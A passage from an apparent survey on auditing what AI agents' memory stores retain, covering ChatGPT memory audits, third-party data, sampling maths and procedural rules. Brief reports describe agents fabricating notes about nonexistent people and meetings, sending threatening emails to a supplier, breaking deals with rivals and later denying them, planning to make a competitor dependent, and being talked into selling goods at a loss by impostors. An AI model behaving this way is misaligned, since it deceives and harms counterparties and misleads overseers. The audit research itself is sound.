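| All the user's messages so far in the conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus entries saved earlier in that conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus entries from past conversations | 84% |

A longer text will contain more of an entry's words whether or not it supports the entry. The last two comparisons also include ChatGPT's own earlier entries, so a mistake it has already saved can count as support for a new one. Word overlap also doesn't measure meaning. If the buyer types "Omar replied late once, but Dana never did" and the assistant saves "Dana replied late once", the entry is false even though every word in it appears in the message.

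In a second, more informative measure from the same paper, GPT-4o compared each entry with the fullest version of the history and rated how well the history supported it. It judged 77% of entries to be directly stated or paraphrased and 14% to be reasonable inferences. It rated another 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted, for a total of 9%, or about 185 entries. Two of the researchers also rated 50 entries and agreed with the model 94% of the time.

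Some of the low ratings were unfair because the model that gave them could not see the files users had uploaded. In one case, the user asked for a cover letter and attached a file, and ChatGPT saved the user's name, which did not appear in the message. In other cases, ChatGPT did save more than the user had said. One user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." This is an inferred fact in the sorting scheme. It is plausible, but the user could have been choosing music for somebody else.

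Dash and colleagues also asked what ChatGPT would retain if it saved something from every message. They trained other models to imitate its memory entries, as part of a proposed defence that rewords a user's questions before ChatGPT receives them. They found personal data in 32% to 35% of the imitations, compared with 28% of the real entries. This comparison probably overstates how much saving from every message would raise the share, because the researchers had dropped messages without personal data unless ChatGPT had saved something from them.

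### A larger count that includes third parties

The GDPR labels and the mental states don't show how many entries concern someone other than the user. In 2026, Garimella looked for such entries in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, using about 1,200 donated ChatGPT histories from India, Brazil, Pakistan and other countries. GPT-5 labelled all 12,112 different entries from the 766 donors who had at least one saved memory.

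About 65% of the entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. The others included these kinds of information, some of which overlap:

| Contents | Entries | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1,770 | 14.6% |
| Identifying information about third parties | 703 | 5.8% |
| Occupations, employers and other economic details | 700 | 5.8% |
| Locations | 509 | 4.2% |
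| Family details | 452 | 3.7% |
| Highly sensitive matters | 84 | 0.7% |

The entries about third parties belonged to 205 users, or 27% of those with any memories. The entries included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, the behaviour of former partners, and what coworkers thought of the user. When a coworker's opinion comes only from the user, it is hearsay, and the coworker has no way to find out that ChatGPT has stored it or to correct it.

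The 5.8% undercounts what ChatGPT had saved about others. Because the label required identifying information about a real person, an entry such as "the user's manager is difficult" might not qualify. The analysis also did not count facts about companies, so it would have missed the supplier's minimum order.

The 84 highly sensitive entries belonged to 46 users and concerned topics such as addiction, immigration status and domestic violence. GPT-5 labelled 23 as medical records, and those that Garimella checked were very specific, down to drug names and doses. GPT-5 labelled six as passwords, but only two contained real credentials: a username and password for a database, and an access token for an analytics account. Most of the others described how a user's login system worked.

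Such mistakes matter most for rare labels. If a model wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless entries as highly sensitive, it would produce about 60 false alarms among 12,112 entries, so most of a list of 84 flagged entries could be wrong. An auditor should read all 84, which takes about an hour, and read a random sample of the unflagged entries to estimate how many the model missed.

Garimella spot-checked some entries but gives no rate of agreement between GPT-5 and human readers, and acknowledges that the results may not be fully correct. The analysis took a few hours and cost less than $10. It roughly agrees with the smaller audit by Dash and colleagues where the two overlap, even though the donors and labelling models were different. Names appear in 14.6% of Garimella's entries and about 11.5% of those in the smaller audit (41% of 28%). Garimella detected a request from the user for only 0.6%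 of entries, even lower than the 4% in the smaller audit.

Both audits cover only saved memories, not the 2025 background profile or the prose summary that followed in 2026, so they cannot show how much ChatGPT retains about people today.

### How many entries to read

Let *p* be the share of entries that contain the kind of fact an auditor is looking for. The chance of finding at least one among *n* random entries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a chance of at least 95%, the auditor has to read

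*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

entries. If 5.8% of the entries identify a third party, that means 51. If 0.7% are highly sensitive, it means 427. An auditor who stops after 51 entries has a 70% chance of seeing no highly sensitive entry at all, so an empty result from a sample of that size is hardly reassuring.

The formula assumes that the reader recognises every case. If the reader spots only four out of five, *p* falls from 5.8% to 4.64% and the number rises from 51 to 64.

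Measuring a rate takes far more reading than finding one example. To estimate a share of about 5.8% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the auditor must read about 525 entries (1.96² × 0.058 × 0.942 / 0.02²).

All these numbers are for an auditor who draws each entry at random from the whole pool. But exports tend to arrive one user at a time, and entries from the same user resemble each other. Someone who often talks about family will have several entries about relatives, while someone who only asks about code may have none. In Garimella's data, the average user had about 16 entries. If third parties turned up independently in 5.8% of entries, a user with 16 entries would have a 62% chance of having at least one that mentions a third party. Only 27% of the users had such an entry, partly because some users probably have many more entries than others.

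An auditor who reads whole lists should therefore treat the user as the unit of sampling and apply the same formula to the share of users:

| | Third parties | Highly sensitive matters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entries | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| Random entries to read | 51 | 427 |
| Share of users with at least one | 26.8% | 6.0% |
| Whole lists to read | 10 | 49 |
| Entries on those lists, on average | 158 | 775 |

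Clustering roughly triples the reading for third parties and nearly doubles it for highly sensitive matters.

To estimate a rate from several entries per user, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of entries read per user and *ρ* measures how alike one user's entries are, from 0 (no more alike than entries from different users) to 1 (identical). With five entries per user and an assumed *ρ* of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the required sample rises from 525 entries to 945. Reading one entry from each of 525 users would avoid the extra work.

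The rates come from people chatting with ChatGPT and will not fit every agent. In the purchasing log, for example, four of the eight possible entries concern the supplier or its staff. An auditor of a business agent should first read a few dozen entries to get a rough rate, then use it to work out how large the full sample needs to be.

### Identifying a person by combining entries

Memory entries that look harmless individually can identify someone when combined. Garimella gives the example of a user who is from Berlin, works as a senior data engineer at SAP, and has a wife named Maria who is pregnant with their second child. Two LinkedIn searches would probably be enough to find him.

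Each extra fact about a person shrinks the group of people who fit. In an invented city of a million adults, if one in 500 works for a certain company, 2,000 people fit. If one in 50 of those has a certain job, 40 are left, and if one in 40 of those has a wife named Maria, one person is left. The wife's name alone would have left 25,000 people. Real facts are rarely this independent of one another, but the group still tends to shrink quickly.

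For the 577 users with at least three entries, Garimella had the model judge each person's entries together. It rated 83% of these users at medium risk of identification and 13 users, or 2.3%, at high risk, usually because a name appeared with an address, a phone number or an employer. Seventeen users had eight or more demographic details spread across their entries. The ratings are the model's estimates, not the results of attempts to identify anyone. The medium-risk category is also so broad that it does little to show whose memories need attention first.

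Removing names from an export does not make people anonymous, because other details can still identify them. For example, "the box supplier's contact until session 4" can only be Dana. Whole conversations contain more such clues than saved entries do. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) study this kind of exposure in complete ChatGPT histories from more than 1,000 users.

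Before combining entries, the auditor has to work out which ones concern the same person. "Dana", "the supplier's old contact" and "she" may all refer to one woman, and two people may share a name. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), AI agents running vending machines could see only the display names of customers who messaged them in Slack. Some customers copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, though no order went through because a person had to approve it. Notes filed under the employee's display name would have merged the employee with the impostors, so an auditor should group entries by account number or email address where possible.

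Combined entries can also expose an organisation. The approval rule and the two order amounts suggest that the purchasing company can pay bills below about 5,000 euros more easily. A supplier who learned this could split a large order into two invoices to avoid the second signature.

### What an exported list leaves out

A count can only include what the auditor can export. Jarin and colleagues tested how much assistants retain beyond the list they show users. They invented two people with about 83 attributes each, including illnesses, family details and bank data, and chose unusual values that a model would be unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026, they worked these facts into ordinary chats with the free versions of five assistants. They then deleted the chats, left persistent memory on, and looked for the facts in three ways.

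| Share of the attributes found | Visible memory list | "What do you remember about me?" | A question about each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Replika, a companion app | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |

Questions about each attribute recovered on average 21 percentage points more than the visible list, or about twice as much. The general question, which most people would think to ask, recovered hardly more than the list. An auditor who counts only exported entries will therefore get a minimum for what memory holds, which in this test was zero for Copilot and Gemini.

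The methods also found partly different facts. For Claude, the list and the specific questions each found 25.3% of the attributes, but all three methods together found 31.3%. For ChatGPT, all three together found 80.7%. Using all three is worthwhile, as is planting a few invented facts beforehand if the auditor controls the account.

An assistant's account of its own memory is usually weak evidence, but a reply that contains an unusual planted value is hard to explain unless the system kept the value somewhere. The test cannot show where the value was kept, though it might be in a hidden part of the memory or in some remnant of the deleted chats. The differences between assistants are also uncertain because the test used only two invented people.

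### Notes about suppliers, customers and rivals

An agent that runs a business has good reason to record who sells what, who has paid and who broke a promise. Developers are building memory into commercial agents, and Anthropic's *Claude for commerce* lists "Personalization and memory" among the skills for agents that serve shoppers. But reports on the best-known experiments with business-running agents mainly cover what the agents did and how much they earned, with little about what they stored.

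In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine by emailing suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. The agent could read only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. For anything older, it had a scratchpad, a store of labelled values and a database that it could search by meaning, none with a set size limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which earned the most on average, wrote a long summary in the scratchpad every day but never reread these summaries. They covered the sales, the stock and whether the day had been good or bad.

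One person also did the task for five hours and wrote down suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which would be needed for the next order. The model mostly kept a log of its own business. The contrast is revealing, but it comes from one model and one human participant, and the model is now old. Backlund and Petersson do not count the entries or sort them by subject.

Excerpts in Vending-Bench show how a false belief about a supplier can last. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock before a delivery arrived, concluded that the supplier, Adrian Everett, had taken its money and sent nothing, and emailed him increasingly extreme legal threats every day. The excerpts contain the emails but no notes about him. The accusation could have carried over into every later session if the agent had saved it as a fact.

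Anthropic's *Project Vend* gives a clear example of a false note. It describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claudius could save notes on such things as its balance and expected cash flow. After a confused episode in which it claimed to be a person, its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that somebody had modified it as an April Fool's joke. Claudius had also described a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, but nobody of that name worked there. An auditor who groups remembered facts by person may therefore find entries for people who don't exist, or statements that real people never made.

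An agent's promise to remember something is poor evidence that it stored the information. In the same report, a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, but the report does not establish that it made a note.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, adds that Claudius received customer relationship software to track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. An auditor would want to examine these records, but Anthropic did not publish their contents or even their number. The shop did better afterwards, but it also had newer models, better research tools and stricter procedures, so the improvement is weak evidence that the customer records were good.

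Andon Labs ran seven vending machines with more than 500 users by August 2025. Its agents can write private notes that they are told nobody else can see, although staff and monitoring models read them. The company's safety report includes many of the agents' messages and some of their reasoning, but none of the notes.

One exchange in that report suggests what an agent's customer file might contain. At a customer's request, an agent rated the person it was addressing in every message, with one score for trust and one for business. It gave one man 10 out of 10 on both while agreeing to sell him $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The scores appear in chat messages, and the report does not establish whether the agent saved them elsewhere. If it did, the agent would find the top scores beside his name in a later session, but no sign that they came from this deal.

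Remembering counterparties should matter more in later versions of the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year in which suppliers may act against the agent's interests. Writing more notes does not guarantee that the agent will avoid such suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model wasted time on strategy notes and sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did.

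In another version, several agents compete. According to Vending Times (2026), Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals in a recent test, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Futurism reports that an earlier Claude model steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. These reports describe conduct but don't show what the agents retained about each other. Without the agents' notes, an outsider cannot tell whether a model lied about a deal or no longer had any record of it.

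The models' reasoning comes closer to recording how they regard a rival. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model's plan to supply a competitor to lock "him into a dependent relationship". The model did not save this plan as a note, but any system that stores complete trajectories would keep it.

Complete histories may contain more about people than the notes do. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk on Andon Labs' work, Petersson (2026) explains that the company copies the accumulated history of a real business and lets agents continue from it in simulation. In one test, it gave each of several models 25 trials from a copy of a radio station's history. Agents also interviewed job applicants by phone and hired staff for the company's shop in San Francisco and its café in Stockholm. A full history of either business would include what those applicants told the agent, as would every copy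 made for testing.

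## Finding what memory holds about procedures and institutional rules

Approval rules are harder for an auditor to find than facts about Dana because they have no name to search for. A rule may be stored as a sentence in a note, a comparison in a script or, as in session 2 of the purchasing log, two order amounts with different outcomes. Work agents collect many facts about procedures and rules because their tasks repeatedly involve the same forms, limits and error messages.

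### Six kinds of procedural fact

| Kind | Example | How an agent could discover it without being told |
|---|---|---|
| Required field | An order needs a cost-centre code | The portal rejects an order, then accepts it with the field filled in |
| Approval limit | Larger orders need a second signature | Small orders pass and large ones wait |
| Who decides | One manager signs all orders for packaging | The same name appears on every approval |
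| Order of steps | The quote has to be attached before the order goes in | The same steps fail in one order and work in another |
| Exception | Repeat orders need no quote | An order passes that the usual rule would have stopped |
| Tool error and its fix | The first request of the day times out | A second attempt works |

An error message often identifies a missing field, so an agent can accurately record that the field is required after one failure. An approval limit is harder to learn because an order that waits for a signature may not show what amount would have passed without one.

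The classes in the sorting scheme still apply to these kinds of entries. For example, an approval limit may be a formal rule or one manager's habit, and an entry about who decides is also a fact about a named person.

### What two designs are meant to keep

MOOSEnger, an agent developed at Idaho National Laboratory, writes input files for MOOSE, a program that simulates physical processes such as heat flow. Abulawi, Li and colleagues describe the agent's four types of memory in *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (2026). A locally run model extracts memories from the agent's work, and Mem0 stores them.

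| Type | When the model extracts it | When the agent receives it |
|---|---|---|
| User preferences | After each turn | From the start of a session |
| Project facts | After each turn | From the start of a session |
| Lessons learned | At the end of a session | When a search matches them to the current prompt |
| Verified error resolutions | At the end of a session | When a search matches them to the current prompt |

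MOOSEnger tests each input file for unbalanced brackets, unknown block names and invalid parameters, then runs MOOSE's own check on it. Repairs are "verified" in the sense that the extraction model uses the results to leave out those that did not work. In the published demonstration, the agent resolved three errors before its file passed, so those fixes would qualify.

This filter is sensible, but passing it shows only that the software accepts the file. Abulawi and colleagues point out that a simulation can run successfully and still be physically wrong. They do not report what the memory contained after use. Their main result, a 90% success rate for GPT-5.2 inside MOOSEnger compared with 5% for the model alone, measures the effect of the whole system, not just its memory.

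Leaving out failed repairs also means the agent may try them again later. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) describes a note-taking agent that deliberately records errors and unproductive strategies, along with the eventual fix or the reason for giving up.

Pedada, Dhavala and Patil (2026), in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, describe a workplace platform whose agents produce dashboards and reports. It keeps four categories of information:

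- **Task specifications** are standing instructions from users, such as showing results of 95% or more in green.
- **Data schemas** list the columns in each data source and summarise their contents.
- **Tool configurations** record which tools are available, what inputs they take and how to log in to them.
- **Output constraints** set out how a finished dashboard must work, for example that it loads its data afresh each time.

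The workplace platform discards the agent's reasoning, its tool logs and the way it recovered from errors, so it would drop the portal's rejection in session 3 of the purchasing log. It would keep the cost-centre code only if the portal's list of inputs marked it as required or a user wrote the rule down. MOOSEnger's design would probably keep the rejection and its fix as a verified error resolution, since the portal accepted the retry. It might also save the two order amounts from session 2 as project facts, which the workplace platform would discard with the tool logs.

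Pedada and colleagues tested the platform on four public datasets. The first session set a formatting rule, including an unusual background colour, and the second asked for an updated dashboard without repeating the rule. The agent met all the requirements in 0 of 12 trials without memory, 8 of 12 with the full transcript of the first session, and 12 of 12 with selective memory. With so few trials, the difference between the full transcript and selective memory is not conclusive.

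The selective version also kept the old dashboard, so the colour may have come from there rather than from the stored instructions. An auditor should therefore check finished work for rules too, because a dashboard or order form can still contain a limit that somebody has removed from the instructions.

Fixed categories can also have gaps. In a separate test on 24 workplace tasks, selective memory failed on only one, which needed data from two files. The platform had described each file separately but had no category for how the files were related. Pedada and colleagues state that none of the four categories contains users' personal data. But task specifications are free text, so a user could easily name someone in one, for example by writing that Omar has to see every quote.

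### What researchers found in working stores

The best evidence of what a work agent actually stores, rather than what its design plans for, comes from *Magnolia* (2026). Magnolia is an assistant for computational chemistry that runs simulations, many of them on a shared computer cluster. It writes provisional entries freely. Some become confirmed entries when a researcher approves them or an automatic check admits them, and a few become standing rules. By 2 September 2026, four projects had produced 411 provisional entries, 116 confirmed ones and four rules.

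| Type of confirmed entry | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General observation or correction | 40 | 34% | The effects of two mutations do not simply add up |
| Scientific finding | 23 | 20% | One way of defining the binding site gives better scores |
| Error resolution | 16 | 14% | Files built from a template have the wrong geometry |
| Failure pattern | 14 | 12% | One method's results depend on the starting shape |
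| Parameter guidance | 13 | 11% | Always request the 72-hour maximum on one part of the cluster |
| Success pattern | 10 | 9% | Lengthening a molecule at one end works better than at the other |

The last four types sound procedural and account for 53 entries, or 46%. This is a rough estimate of the procedural share, because the example of a success pattern is a finding about chemistry, and some of the 40 general observations are probably about procedure. An auditor has to relabel entries like these because a system's own types do not separate procedural entries from the rest. The 72-hour entry is the clearest case of an institutional rule, since it records a limit on the use of a shared machine.

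In the largest project, 103 entries recorded operational errors and failures, which the researchers sorted into 28 classes. Failed file transfers were the most common, with 17 entries. The researchers turned only four classes into standing rules: memory limits for jobs running at the same time, maximum running times, checks on input files, and a convention for weighting scores. They wrote a rule at once if a mistake concerned something the researcher already knew, regardless of how often the mistake had occurred.

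Nobody recorded those four kinds of error again after the rules came in, while 19 of the other 24 kinds recurred at least once. The work was changing at the same time, so this is weak evidence that the rules prevented errors. The record does show that counting repetitions is a poor way to find institutional rules, because the most common problem was just an unreliable connection.

The timing of the entries is a better guide. Of the 28 classes, 14 had appeared by 15 June, two weeks after the first entry. Another 12 appeared from 16 to 18 June, when the team submitted a large batch of jobs and introduced new analysis methods. Only two appeared later. An auditor with limited time should read the oldest entries first, then those written just after a change in the work.

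Magnolia's store also contained conventions that a model could not work out for itself. The researchers replayed one task that required describing a molecule in the project's own format. All four runs without memory got the chemistry right but missed the conventions, and all four runs with memory followed them. Comparing answers with memory on and off is therefore a good way to find unwritten practices. In another replayed task, the agent repeated an outdated setting from memory until somebody corrected the entry.

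Agents can spread such material across many files. Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard* (2026) tracks every edit that three agents made to their text files over 22 days. Only 71 of the 707 edits were to `MEMORY.md`. The others were to daily logs, task systems and essays, so an auditor who opened only `MEMORY.md` would miss 90% of the edits.

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a group of agents that turned mathematics into computer-checkable form and accumulated 453 memory files. About 80 of these were notes on progress or status, which are procedural only while the task lasts. In *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026), an agent retrieved 797 different entries over 500 programming tasks. It used a few often and most rarely, so a list of the most-used entries would represent that store poorly.

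Reading individual entries can reveal more than counting them. In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer questions about a database and printed some of the notes that a second agent wrote afterwards. One note recorded that a certain calculation gave the wrong average price, 52.96, and that the right one was 96.23, but not how to calculate it. Another referred later agents to a table by a name that no longer existed. When the note-writing agent could query the database before saving a note, it recorded which tables to combine and which rows to leave out.

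A memory system can also be nearly empty because the agent rarely writes to it. Rombaut found that some coding agents have a tool for writing notes, and Anthropic intends Claude Code's automatic notes to hold build commands, debugging insights and preferences. But *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports five runs in which a coding agent wrote at most one voluntary note per run, even though its memory tools worked and it was repeatedly told to use them.

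Software faults can have the same result. In IBM's assistant CUGA, one code path never called the function that saves memories. Jayaram and colleagues discovered this only after a 50-task evaluation found no significant benefit from memory. The agent in *Organon* (2026) built a digest from the first line of each report, but on one task that line was always the same introduction, so the digest contained nothing useful until the agent changed it. Before drawing conclusions from a store's design, an auditor should confirm that the store grows during use and then read a few entries.

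### How outcomes reveal a rule that nobody stated

An agent can learn a rule from the results of its own actions. Jayaram and colleagues give an example from IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, a platform for office assistants. An assistant submitted an expense claim with a receipt in HEIC, an unsupported image format, and had to convert the receipt and resubmit the claim. It then saved a guideline to convert unsupported receipts before submitting. When another employee's claim included a receipt as a TIFF image, the assistant converted it to PDF first and submitted the claim only once.

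This worked, although one failure with one format is weak evidence for a general rule about formats. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much an agent can learn from such limited feedback. Their agent served customers of a simulated bank, could search about 700 policy documents, and attempted each of 97 tasks four times. Using Mistral Large, it succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory. With memory, it succeeded in 10.3% when told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and in 17.0% when also given the correct actions after a failure.

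The agent is instructed to save only lessons that the feedback supports. After a success, it writes a rule such as "WHEN this situation arises, THEN take this action". After a failure with no correction, it may record only what to avoid, because it does not know what would have worked. This is a good policy for any agent that learns from outcomes. But the results come from a company that develops the memory service, and the simulated bank gave perfectly reliable feedback.

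Access to official results does not always improve an agent's performance. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested an agent that kept notes while it did physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. On four tasks where the layout varied, hiding the official results lowered its success rate from 95.0% to 77.5%. But across all eight tasks, hiding them lowered success on four, raised it on three and made no difference on one.

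For an approval limit, it is possible to calculate how much the outcomes reveal. Let *L* be the largest order that passed, *U* the smallest order that waited, and *T* the limit. If orders up to and including *T* pass and all larger ones wait, then

*L* ≤ *T* < *U*

In the purchasing log, *L* is 4,800 euros and *U* is 5,200, so the limit lies in a bracket 400 euros wide. A new order narrows the bracket only if its amount falls between *L* and *U*.

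Now suppose the limit is 5,000 euros and the company places *n* orders, each equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10,000. The bracket starts at the full 10,000 euros. The chance that no order falls within *d* euros below the limit is (1 − *d*/10,000)ⁿ. Adding this up over every *d* from 0 to 5,000 gives the average gap below the limit, and the average gap above it is the same. Together they make

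average width = 20,000 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ⁺¹) / (*n* + 1)

After 19 orders, the average width is about 1,000 euros.

An agent that chose the amounts could do much better by always ordering for the midpoint of the current bracket, which halves the bracket each time. Its first order, for 5,000 euros, would pass. The next six, for 7,500, 6,250, 5,625, 5,312.50, 5,156.25 and about 5,078 euros, would wait. These seven orders would place the limit between 5,000 and about 5,078 euros.

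| Number of orders | Average width with random amounts | Width with halving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,833 euros | 2,500 euros |
| 4 | 3,875 euros | 625 euros |
| 7 | 2,490 euros | 78 euros |
| 19 | 1,000 euros | 0.02 euros |

It would take 255 random orders to bring the average down to 78 euros. The purchasing log reached 400 euros with only two orders because both happened to fall close to the limit.

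An agent should not place orders just to find a limit. In this example, six of the seven orders would have sent someone a needless signature request, and asking the finance department would be easier. But orders placed for other reasons are also informative, because anyone who can read the order history can calculate the bracket from whatever amounts it contains.

### When the bracket is wrong

These calculations assume one fixed limit based only on the amount of the order. They also assume that every order above the limit waits for approval, every other order passes, and the agent learns the result immediately. Real approvals can break any of these assumptions.

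**The limit depends on the approver.** Suppose one manager can approve up to 3,000 euros alone and another up to 6,000. If the second manager approved the order for 4,800 euros and the first held the one for 5,200, the log would look the same as it does now, but neither limit would lie between those amounts. If the first manager later held an order for 4,000 euros, the smallest held order would be below the largest approved one, which a single fixed limit cannot explain. Even without such an overlap, there could be more than one limit, because the orders that would reveal it may never have come up. To separate the two limits, the agent has to record who handled each order, which adds facts about named people to the store.

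If the company raises the limit to 6,000 euros and an order for 5,500 passes, that result contradicts the old bracket. If every later order is below 4,800 euros, nothing contradicts the old bracket and it stays in memory. An auditor can recalculate the bracket from recent orders alone, but it will usually be wider because there are fewer orders.

*Experience Rot* (2026) measured how out-of-date experience affects agents by testing six models after five different changes to their tools. The agents succeeded 46% of the time when the experience came from an earlier task they had done themselves, and 88% of the time when the researchers had written the record of the earlier task and included a step that read back the saved result. The agents copied that step, checking their first change in 84% of runs, compared with 30% after their own earlier task. A stored procedure is therefore safer if it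 includes a check on the result. Tests that use tidy, invented histories can make an agent's memory look more reliable than it is.

The order for 5,200 euros may have waited for a reason other than its size. A real case comes from AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies work in shared chat rooms. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), a summary written by a model, describes how the agents tried to find the minimum length of their memory files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had saved a memory of 6,486 characters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then failed to save one of about 4,000. The actual minimum was 7,500 characters, although those two outcomes suggest one between 4,000 and 6,486. The minimum applied only when an agent had to shorten a memory that had grown too long, and Sonnet had been adding to its memory. Gemini learned the right number from the system's message.

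**The feedback is misleading.** In one of Magnolia's early projects, the agent ran a batch of simulations with settings meant for a shorter molecule. The simulations finished without an error, but their scores were misleadingly poor. An order above the limit can also go through because nobody checked it, and one such order is enough to put *L* in the wrong place.

### Searching every store for the same rule

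To find out what an agent retains about one rule, an auditor can follow these steps:

1. List the forms the rule could take. For the approval limit, these include "5,000", "5000" and "5k", words such as "signature", "approval" and "waiting", and the names of people who approve orders.
2. Search the notes, rule lists, transcripts, checkpoints and finished documents, and read the code of any skills.
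3. Trace every match to the events behind it.
4. Collect the outcomes from the logs, with the amount, date, approver and any message for each order. Calculate *L* and *U*, and look for crossings.
5. Set aside every entry that states the rule, and ask what a reader could still infer from the rest.

The second step covers so many places because rules can move from one form to another. In AI Village, Claude Opus 4.7 had a stored rule against sending duplicate messages but sent them anyway. GPT-5.5 responded to the problem by writing a script that blocks duplicates.

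For the purchasing agent, with the ordering skill from the earlier example, the search might find the following:

| Store | What it contains | Does a search for "5,000" find it? | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team memory | "Orders above 5,000 euros need a second signature" | Yes | A firm rule, with no sign that it is a guess |
| Ordering skill | `total > 5000` | No, because the code has no comma | The same limit |
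| Extracted facts | 4,800 euros passed; 5,200 euros waited | No | A limit between the two amounts, if there is a single limit |
| Order checkpoint | The 5,200-euro order lacks a signature | No | Some orders of this size need one |
| Session database | Both orders in full | No, unless a message mentions the figure | The same bracket, and perhaps another reason for the delay |

Auditors often find more in the last step than they expect. Suppose the store contained thirty orders between 4,900 and 4,990 euros and none above 5,000. Even if no order was delayed and no entry mentions a limit, a reader would reasonably suspect that the buyers know of one and stay below it. Approval emails that always come from the same person suggest who decides, even if the agent has never saved a note saying so. A general rule like ExpeL's, such as "Allow extra time for large orders", can also be a clue that size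 matters and that the logs are worth searching.

The matches in the table's five stores all trace back to the same two orders, so the auditor should report one inference with several copies.

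## Testing whether retained facts are true, current and used

An auditor who has found every entry about the supplier still has to check whether the entries are true and current, and whether the agent acts on them. To help with this, the auditor can trace an entry to its source, plant an invented fact and follow it over many sessions, open a new session with access only to the saved files, or remove one entry and compare the agent's behaviour with and without it.

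### Tracing an entry to its source

1. Find the message or event behind the entry. If the entry has no provenance, search the raw logs from before its creation date for its names and numbers.
2. Compare the entry with its source. Check whom the statement concerns, who made it, the exact value and how certain the speaker was.
3. Search later messages for anything that changes or withdraws the statement.
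4. Mark the entry as supported, distorted, out of date or without a source.

Distorted entries are easy to miss because most of their words are right. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Mem0. A user's budget app, PennyTrack, worked with ZephyrBank, while another person, Alex, had an app that worked with StarlingBank. Mem0 saved the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" referred to, and no entry linked PennyTrack to ZephyrBank. When the researchers asked about the user's app, the agent named StarlingBank.

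An entry can also match its source and still be false, because the speaker was wrong. The supplier's notice is enough to confirm a minimum order, but a remark that the finance department answers faster before noon needs checking against the department's reply times. Tracing entries to their sources can also expose those written by people who were not authorized to write to the store. *Hidden in Memory* demonstrates that outsiders can plant false entries in an assistant's memory.

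In the audit of 65 ChatGPT users described earlier, about 9% of entries had weak or no support. At that rate, a random sample of 50 entries would almost certainly include some such entries.

### Planting a fact and checking it at intervals

1. State a harmless invented fact once in an ordinary session, with a value that a model would be unlikely to guess. For the purchasing agent, it could be that the supplier's sample box has the label Q-17.
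2. In later sessions, mention the labels on other suppliers' boxes. Plant another fact and later change its value.
3. After 5, 10, 20 and 50 sessions, copy the agent's stores and work only in the copy. Otherwise, asking about the fact could make the agent save it again.
4. In the copy, search for the value, ask for it directly, and set a task that depends on it.

The test fails if the value is no longer in the store, if the store now links it to another supplier, or if the agent gives a different value even though the right one is still stored.

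Zhu and colleagues ran a large version of this test on ten memory systems. Simulated users went through 50 sessions each, about 122,000 tokens in total, and stated the test facts in the first eight. Later sessions contained similar facts about other people. A program scored the answers against a key, so the results did not depend on a model's judgement.

One user mentioned in session 4 that they were loyal to VelvetEssence, a fictional cosmetics brand, and never mentioned it again. The table shows what happened to this fact in two kinds of memory, a summary that GPT-6 Luna rewrote after every session and a notebook of short notes that GPT-4o mini edited.

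| Checked at session | Rewritten summary | Edited notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Brand present, right answer | Brand present, right answer |
| 12, 16 and 20 | Brand present, right answer | Brand present, but the answer is a neighbour's brand |
| 25 and 30 | Brand present, right answer | Brand gone, no answer |
| 35 | Brand gone, no answer | Brand gone, the answer is a colleague's brand |
| 40 | Brand gone, no answer | Brand gone, the answer is a roommate's brand |
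| 45 | Brand gone, wrong brand | Brand gone, the answer is a roommate's brand |
| 50 | Brand gone, no answer | Brand gone, the answer is a roommate's brand |

The summary lost the brand because the line about it was near the end. By session 30, the summary had grown from 340 to 1,255 words, and that line had moved from 40% of the way through to 93%. Each rewrite from session 31 to 35 exceeded the word limit, so the program cut 159 to 630 words from the end of each.

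The notebook's errors began earlier. GPT-4o mini recorded VelvetEssence as a preferred store, so the neighbour's brand was the only one noted with the word "cosmetics". After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

Across all the simulated users, each type of memory had its own weakness. These are the results with GPT-6 Luna:

| Memory system | Facts missing from the store at session 50 | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with a wrong version | Extra facts lost after a change of model |
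|---|---|---|---|---|
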